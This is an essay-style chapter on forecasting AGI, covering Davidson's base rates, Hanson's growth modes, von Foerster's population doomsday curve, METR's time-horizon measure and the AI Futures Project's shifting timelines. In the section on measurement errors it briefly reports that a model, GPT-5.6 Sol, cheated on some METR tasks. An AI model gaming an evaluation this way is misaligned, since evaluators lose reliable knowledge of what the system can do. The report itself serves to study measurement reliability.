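If someone starts with a 1/100 chance of success per trial and then sees 100 failures, their estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the drop too small with ten and too large with a tenth, and settled on values between 0.5 and 1. That range is a judgement about what feels reasonable, but the choice makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low. With one virtual success, a traveller in an unknown country who sees ten dry days should lower a starting estimate of 1/2 for the daily chance of rain to 1/12, but a starting estimate of 1/50 only to 1/60.

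Davidson concluded from this that decades of failure are weak evidence that AGI is still far off. In this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% does so mostly because AGI looked extremely hard from the start, and the lack of success since 1956 has added little to that doubt.

The estimate also depends on the year the count starts. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson got an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 when counting from 1956 and 12% when counting from 2000. Counting from 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to save themselves work, gave 0.2%. But people in early years did hardly any work that could count as an attempt at AGI. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to 4% or 5%.

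### Counting researchers and computers

Calendar years may be a poor measure of effort even after 1956, since far more people work on AI now than did then. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Percentages make sense if nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs, because then going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is about as likely to produce it as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

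Davidson used American data for 1930 to 2014 to set normal growth for a research field at 4.3% a year, and the growth in published papers to set AI's at 11%. At those rates, a year of AI research counts as about two and a half trials, compared with one for an ordinary field. The 70 years since 1956 then count as about 174 trials, and the next ten as about 25. With N still at 300, the chance for the next decade is 25/498, or 5%, almost double the figure for calendar years. The increase is less than two and a half times because the faster growth also adds to the past failures.

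A trial can also be a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson started from the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 computing had become a hundred billion times cheaper and the largest training run cost about $4.6 million, so the amount of computation had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude. Davidson expected it to grow by another three to six by 2036, depending mainly on whether the largest run would then cost $100 million or $100 billion. With so many trials, the virtual failures assumed at the start have less effect on the estimate.

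| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These are Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The central estimate for computation is so high partly because Davidson gave half the weight to versions that start counting late. Some of these start only once a training run has used as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks.

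Davidson then combined the three definitions, giving each a starting weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Setting several inputs low at once reduced the 2036 figure to 1%, and setting them high raised it to 18%. Using the same curve, Epoch AI estimates that the chance reaches 10% in roughly 2044 and puts the median after 2100.

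Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. That date has now passed, and by then surveyed researchers had moved their dates for HLMI earlier, presumably because they were watching what the machines could do. Davidson's calculation leaves out that progress because it assumes an isolated observer who learns only that five more years have passed without AGI.

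### What a first trial could be

A common complaint about this method is that "the first trial" doesn't refer to anything. Nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1957, so the chance that year was nearly zero, not 1/300. Inventions don't generally seem to have a constant chance of success. A thousand Greek inventors working for a century would not have produced an electric light bulb, because they had no electrical supply to run it and no pump that could remove the air from the glass. By the late nineteenth century, somebody was almost bound to make a good one. Thomas Edison's tests of thousands of plant fibres for a filament do look like a series of equal trials, but they took up only a short period at the end of the light bulb's long history.

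Davidson argues that the simple model's unrealistic shape matters less than it seems to. In one alternative model, AGI requires ten steps in a fixed order, so the yearly chance of reaching it starts near zero, rises to a peak and slowly declines. Davidson gave this model the same chance of success within the first hundred years as the simple model. After about fifty years, the yearly chances in the two models were within a factor of two of each other. In another version, where AGI consists of a hundred independent parts, the chance of reaching it by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%.

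The agreement depends on the isolated observer not knowing how many steps are left. As far as they know, there might be only one. Someone with good reason to believe that three hard steps remain should expect a longer wait, but the method can't take that knowledge into account.

The first-trial probability is easier to defend as a way of stating the total probability over many years. With one virtual success, a 1/300 chance in the first year is equivalent to even odds within 299 years, and a person can accept those odds without any particular belief about 1957. It is harder to justify choosing 299 years rather than 75 or 1,000.

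### Four classes for one event

Davidson based the first-trial probability mainly on a list of 11 ambitious goals that researchers in various fields of science and engineering had set and reached. The median time to reach them was 75 years. Taken at face value, this suggests a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a chance of about 6% for the next decade. But the list leaves out goals that nobody reached, so Davidson lowered the estimate to 1/300. There is no record of abandoned scientific goals against which to check this correction.

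Sceptics prefer to group the singularity with failed doomsdays and the promises of earlier AI researchers, whose dated predictions have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted past population figures with a curve that goes to infinity at a definite time. Their paper's title gave the date of this doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026, which passed last month with world population still finite. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), calls such models infamous warnings against taking one's model too literally.

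If forty predictions of this sort had come due and all had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/42 chance of coming true. But any list of doomsday predictions compiled by survivors can contain only failures, whatever the true risk was. Most inventions that do arrive, such as flying machines, were also promised too early. Past failures are therefore a good reason to ignore a prophet's date, but they are almost no evidence of when the machines will be ready.

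The singularity might also belong with general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of an economy, such as steam power, electricity and the computer. These arrive fairly often. But in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson points out that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology, including the computer, changed it much. If AI is like the computer, it may change every office in the world without causing a singularity.

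Very few technologies have transformed work and society as much as AGI might. Davidson assumed that two developments in history had done so and spread them over time in proportion to technological progress, which gave an upper limit of 1/130 for the first-trial probability.

Farming and industry are the obvious candidates for such transformations. Hanson puts them in a class of their own, and on his view the singularity would be the next member and may be overdue.

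Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data do not show which class to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. The cases in a narrow class are more alike, but there are fewer of them. Davidson also looked at famous mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson had better data for this class than for any other, but thought it the least relevant to AGI. Averaging over several classes is sensible, but still requires choosing weights. Davidson thought it hard to justify a first-trial probability below 1/3,000 or above 1/50, and that range alone puts the chance of AGI in the next decade anywhere from 0.3% to 7.8%.

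### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's reference class produces dates. He used estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce, going back two million years. For most of that time the figures are really population estimates, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit the series well.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world product |
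|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

To join one mode x to the next mode y, Hanson used the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting values were 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry. Because the change to industry was so gradual, industry becomes dominant only in 2020, and the economy Hanson was describing still doubled about every 15 years rather than every six.

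Each new mode grew well over a hundred times faster than the last. If the next one does the same, the world economy will double in about two weeks. Hanson's version for IEEE Spectrum uses the 15-year doubling time and estimates that growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, with the economy doubling in between a week and a month. He thought human-level machine intelligence was the most likely cause, because wages make up most of the cost of nearly everything.

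To estimate the date, Hanson assumed that each mode of growth lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry has already gone through more doublings than hunting or farming did, and matching their counts would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. The largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before there were people, and if industry lasts for as many doublings, the transition comes in 2072. Counting only the growth of the dominant mode gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. A model that adds four exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. All of these dates come from one author and one set of data.

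Hanson's other writing from June 1998 widens the range of estimates. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, projected a possible transition within about 50 years to growth with a doubling time of between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay that explains growth through the supply and demand of capital, put the fast growth mode about 150 years away.

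Hanson tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. Hanson's preferred three-mode model predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual growth rate, 6.4 years per doubling, was almost perfect. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable for timing than for growth rates.

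Recent growth doesn't help the case either. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that extending the long-run pattern points to enormous increases in growth over the coming century, but that growth in the past half-century has fallen far behind that pattern. In another abstract of his paper, Hanson claims only that the history "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. That caution seems right, since there are only two past transitions to go on, or three if brains count.

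### Imagining a different history

A model like Hanson's is hard to test because it rests on a pattern rather than a known cause. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, complain that people who group cases rarely justify the grouping except by saying the cases look alike. They propose a counterfactual resiliency check, in which the forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and considers whether the model would still have been true. If a small accident would have broken the pattern, either the pattern is a coincidence or the model contains a hidden assumption.

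Armstrong and colleagues think Hanson's model does badly when tested against ways history could have gone differently. Climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few regions and delayed farming. An industrial revolution might have started among the ancient Greeks, or much later than it did if Europe had lacked coal. But they could find no easy way to break Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, as long as technological civilisation survived. Arguably, Moore's law also needs a free market, in which case the test has exposed an assumption that people seldom state.

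The criticism affects Hanson's dates more than his count of doublings. World product took about 900 years to double under farming, so an industrial revolution 900 years later would have added only one doubling to the farming era, and one 2,000 years earlier would have removed about two. If the next transition depends on the number of doublings, and the economy now doubles every 15 years, such changes would shift the forecast by only 15 to 30 years. Hanson also suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, which would justify counting doublings, but nobody has shown that such a threshold exists for AI.

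Laplace's rule ignores how much progress AI research has made. If research had stalled in 1960 and the best program of 2026 could barely play draughts, the rule would still count 70 failures and give a 12% chance of success in the next ten years.

### The curriculum project

The best-known argument for using base rates anyway comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Beware the "inside view"*, Kahneman recounts assembling a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team met every Friday afternoon for about a year, outlined the syllabus, wrote a couple of chapters and tried out some lessons. Everyone felt it was going well. Kahneman then asked each member to estimate how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, according to the study guide LitCharts.

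One member was Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development whose estimate had been as hopeful as the rest. Kahneman asked him how similar teams had fared. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their team compared with the others, he answered, "We're below average, but not by much." The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

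Fox had known all the relevant facts when he made his hopeful estimate, but he had not connected them with his own project. Mistakes like his are the reason for taking the outside view. People who look only at the details of their own plan imagine how it will go if nothing goes wrong, and they leave out the delays that hit other teams. Planners now use the method for large public works, and *The outside view*, a chapter on decision making, gives the Edinburgh trams and London's Crossrail as examples.

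But Fox had an unusually good reference class. The earlier teams had done the same kind of work, he knew how each of them had ended, and nobody in the room could name a better class. People who forecast the singularity have none of these advantages. The story gives them good reason to distrust a schedule that assumes everything goes to plan, but it doesn't help them decide whether to compare AI with farming or with flying machines.

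### When a base rate should give way

Base rates are useful to people who know little else about a case. The traveller who has counted ten dry days should stop relying on that count when a black cloud appears overhead. Davidson accepts this and offers the 8% as a starting point to adjust using other evidence. Epoch AI adds that the method makes no sense for anyone who knows what fraction of the work is done. For example, if Kahneman's team had finished all but one chapter, Fox's figure of seven years would not have mattered.

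How far evidence should move a base rate depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the event is near than if it is far away. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if near / chance of the evidence if far)

A chance of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't raises the odds to 10 to 37, or 21%. The same evidence raises Laplace's 12% to 58%, but the 0.3% at the bottom of Davidson's range to only 3%. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree a good deal because they started from different reference classes.

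Much of what people offer as evidence has a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning they would be about as likely to see it if their forecast were wrong. The 1960s had confident researchers, rising investment and impressive demonstrations, and AGI was still at least sixty years away. The good mood in Kahneman's team was equally weak evidence that it would finish on time, since the teams that never finished had presumably enjoyed their first year too. Details like these should not move an estimate far from the base rate, because the failures in the reference class had them as well.

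Forecasters should depart from the base rate when they have evidence of something the past failures lacked, especially if it changes the process that produced the base rate. AI systems that do a growing share of AI research would be an example, because no earlier decade had them and they could speed up the trials themselves. Wishful thinking is also less likely to distort this evidence when somebody has measured it and the forecaster said beforehand what result would count against an early date.

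The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have in effect made such an adjustment. Their answers imply a roughly 20% chance that a majority of them will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the base rate for those 13 years is 3.4%. Ignoring differences in definition, moving from that base rate to the experts' figure requires evidence about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2039 as if it does not. A count of past failures cannot show whether AI's measured progress is evidence that strong.

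## Extending trends to a date

Forecasters who want to use AI's measured progress usually extend a trend. They pick a measure, fit a curve to its past values and see when the curve reaches a level that they think matters. If the measure stands at h today, doubles every T months and has to reach a threshold H, the wait in months is

T × log₂(H / h)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold. Growing 32-fold takes five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months and 35 months if each takes seven. A factor-of-two error in today's value or the threshold shifts the date by one doubling time, however distant the threshold is. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so it shifts distant dates more. The formula also assumes exponential growth, so if the doubling time changes, the date can be wrong by any amount.

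### Judging growth by eye

Few people can project exponential growth intuitively. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, described as a pollution index in successive years, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who adds the latest yearly increase five times gets 613.

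Often, about two-thirds of participants gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. The underestimates were worse for series that grew faster. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience of growth processes.

People who judge AI progress this way will expect each threshold too late. A logarithmic graph fixes most of the problem, because every doubling takes up the same height, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. The experiment is a reason to calculate instead of guessing, but it isn't evidence that a particular quantity will keep growing exponentially. A straight line is easy to extend past the point where the growth stops.

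### Growth that becomes infinite

An exponential curve is finite at every date, but in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the second 16, the third 8, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years, and the curve goes to infinity at a point that mathematicians call a singularity.

The doomsday forecast that von Foerster published in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used a curve of this kind. Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth. The three authors thought that people were different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster per head. In symbols,

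dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population and a and k are constants. The solution is N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, which becomes infinite when the date t reaches t₀. Fitting this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%, which is impressive for a formula with three numbers fitted to two thousand years of patchy data. The point 0.87 of the way through the year falls on 13 November. The paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, and predicted that our descendants would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

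| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For decades after publication, the real population ran slightly ahead of the formula. Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. A forecaster who checked the formula every few years would have seen encouraging results for more than thirty years.

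Population growth began to slow after the 1960s, mainly because birth rates fell (Faktoje, 2024). The feedback in the model depended on people using better technology to have more children, which they increasingly chose not to do. The 24 data points could not have shown this change because it had not happened yet.

Simple arithmetic could have shown that the curve had to fail before its date. The curve implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until that date, which passes 5% in 2007 and reaches 53% at the start of 2025. A population can't grow faster than its birth rate, and birth rates have rarely been much above 5% a year, even in countries with very large families.

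The authors calculated that Charlemagne, using their formula and the population data of his time, could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These estimates converge on the date at which one curve becomes infinite, but the authors assumed that curve rather than testing it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, shows that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the old data reasonably well if the exponent is changed to 1.17, so the choice of exponent alone can move the date by more than seventy years.

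### METR's time horizon

Forecasters of AI progress have no single measure as natural as a head count. The one they have used most is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It measures an AI system's ability by how much time a skilled person would need for the tasks the system can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

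P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI is usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

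The two horizons also depend on each other because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the measure's limits. If a new system does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the system's 80% horizon even though it does no worse on short tasks.

### From hours to a work-year

In May 2026 the leading 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. A work-month of 167 hours is 5.8 doublings from that level, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings from it.

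| Threshold at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| Work-year | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

Both growth rates come from METR's data. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days, or seven months, over the longer record. Forecasters get the faster rate if they use only recent years, which contain fewer models, and the slower one if they use the whole record, which includes systems very unlike today's. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

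Suppose someone can't choose between the two thresholds or between the two rates, and so gives each of the four dates an equal chance. The probability reaches 50% in June 2029. If this person then allows a 20% chance that no task length is enough, because an AI could pass every test of this kind and still be unable to do the job, the chance of each date falls from 25% to 20%. The curve fitted to the past hasn't changed, but the probability now reaches only 40% in June 2029. It passes 50% in September 2029 and stops at 80% in October 2031, so it never reaches 90%.

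METR updated the measure on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours, models improving at that rate would reach a work-month in about seven months (mid-2027) and a work-year in about 20 months (summer 2028). If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are, models would still fail half the tasks of those lengths on those dates. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about five and a half times shorter than its 50% horizon, and the same gap here would put the 80% dates nine months later.

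### Errors in the measure

The earlier task suite had become too easy. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks that long among the 228. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Claude Opus 4.6, the range of uncertainty ran from about 5 hours to 66, which is more than three and a half doublings, or well over a year at the faster rate.

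The scoring can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks in June 2026, and METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. At four months per doubling, the difference between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

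Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend treating the human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the faster growth rate that would move a forecast date by only five months. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals remains untested. If it did, the growth rate would be wrong as well.

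A doubling of AI's time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems with a flexible curve and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth within the 2-to-30-minute range may reflect the choice of human time as the scale.

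Naam (2026) objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's original tasks had clear instructions and answers a computer could check, while ordinary work is messier. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is five doublings, which would make every date in the table 20 to 35 months later. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies, which would make the dates later still.

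Naam discusses the reply that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This reply deserves some weight, because if more than a fifth of short tasks have no solution, even a perfect AI cannot reach 80% success on them and so has no 80% horizon. Another reply is that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead of both companies. Neither reply shows that the benchmark gives the right number for real work, and Naam's evidence makes it hard to use the horizon to forecast directly when companies can replace staff.

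For its November update, METR gave AI systems some less well-defined tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress in coding may not carry over to choosing a research direction. If the singularity depends on work like choosing research directions, a forecaster needs a trend for that kind of work.

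### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed series of trend forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. He still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

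One of the forecasts behind the scenario extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 36 more, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This curve has the same form as von Foerster's, with an exponent of about 6.6 instead of 0.99.

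The forecast gives two reasons to expect the trend in task length to bend upwards. First, an AI that can do everything people can do wouldn't start to fail at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Second, going from one-year projects to two-year projects probably takes fewer new skills than going from one week to two. These arguments make some bend plausible, but they don't show when it starts or why each doubling should be 10% faster than the last.

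A blogger who writes as titotal made this objection at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that the data did not support the curve and that its date hardly depends on the AI's starting ability. With the figures above, a start at 3.1 hours and a first doubling of four months, the accelerating curve reaches a work-year in 25 months. If the AI could only manage tasks a thousand times shorter, about 11 seconds, the curve would get there in 35 months, only ten months later. Under exponential growth, the same handicap would add 40 months.

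titotal also pointed out that a graph the team had circulated did not show the curve that the model used. Eli Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted this and some other faults, and revised the model. He defended the upward bend on the grounds already given, and said that the team's forecasts also drew on judgement from outside the model.

In METR's own comparison, a simple exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. Later results also count heavily against the published accelerating curve, though they don't rule out an acceleration that starts later. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread about GPT-5, noted that the curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes at 80% success. The leading figure was still below four hours the following May.

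### Four sets of dates in a year

Around the start of 2026, the team replaced the old forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulated how computing power and research produce better AI, and how better AI speeds up the research. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The model used time horizons to estimate how far off the Automated Coder was.

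| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Halstead's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | none published | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | none published | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the first move. METR's new task suite showed faster growth, and newly tested models had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

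Under the simple formula, going from 3.1 hours to three work-years takes 60 months at the old doubling rate. Lowering the threshold to one work-year shortens this by 9 months, speeding up the doublings shortens it by 16, and both changes together shorten it by 23. The new threshold was a judgement about one model, so about a third of the shift in this simplified version would come from an impression rather than from the trend. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had also compared events with *AI 2027* itself and put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%.

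In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave up using time horizons as their main measure. They no longer thought it clear which horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. They now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If today's uplift is u and an Automated Coder corresponds to U, the wait is

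T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Reaching that threshold takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32 adds less than four months, so having a vague milestone matters much less here than it did with time horizons.

The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. METR found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought these figures too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about 4. Changing the uplift in the formula from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast from the spring of 2030 to September 2027, a difference of more than two and a half years.

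The team also tried extending the trend in AI companies' revenue, and found that revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for greater confidence, but it is a weak one because the same three people chose the inputs to all three methods. They concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

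Their final forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo put the 90% date for an Automated Coder in April 2030, Halstead in January 2050 and Lifland in October 2070. Lifland had added time for unknown faults in the model. He had done the same in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and his own median was 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. The team's dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a political decision to slow down would delay the event without making the forecasts wrong.

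### The November extrapolations

In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November, in the largest revision, Lifland and colleagues all moved their dates for it to 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The main reason was METR's report that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The team calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team then extended several other trends.

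| What the forecast extends | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

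These dates are close together, but most of them rely in some way on evidence from Anthropic, much of it from the company's own staff. If those employees overrate how much AI helps them, or METR misjudged the acceleration, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The February date is also weak because it comes from keeping only the simulated runs that match the new figure. This assumes that the model is basically sound and that the world is on one of the model's fastest paths. But the model gave that figure less than a 4% chance, so the model may instead be wrong. The authors suspect that it is, and they looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

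Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates from the same report. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The growth is hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's model, but the feedback comes from AI systems speeding up research instead of people improving technology. This feedback is easier to believe in because companies want better AI and it doesn't depend on people deciding to have more children. But each round of improvement still needs chips, experiments and perhaps new ideas, and any of these could slow progress.

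A few months of data can also fit more than one explanation of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's models with different trend lines. One version, which fits the points quite well, has a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper slope would still change the forecast, because a jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more. METR had to redact much of the evidence that might show how much each contributed to the improvement.

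## Why discoveries are hard to date

Anyone who extends a trend to a date assumes that the discoveries still missing will arrive at about the old rate. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know such a thing. Popper was attacking thinkers, Marx among them, who believed they had found laws that history must follow. The core of the argument is short:

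1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

It is easy to accept that the singularity depends on the growth of knowledge, since people would have to learn a great deal before they could build such machines. Whether anyone can predict that growth is more debatable. Popper argued that nobody can, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could state next year's theory, along with the grounds for believing it, would already have the theory. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes a rim, spokes and an axle, and realises that he has just invented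 it.

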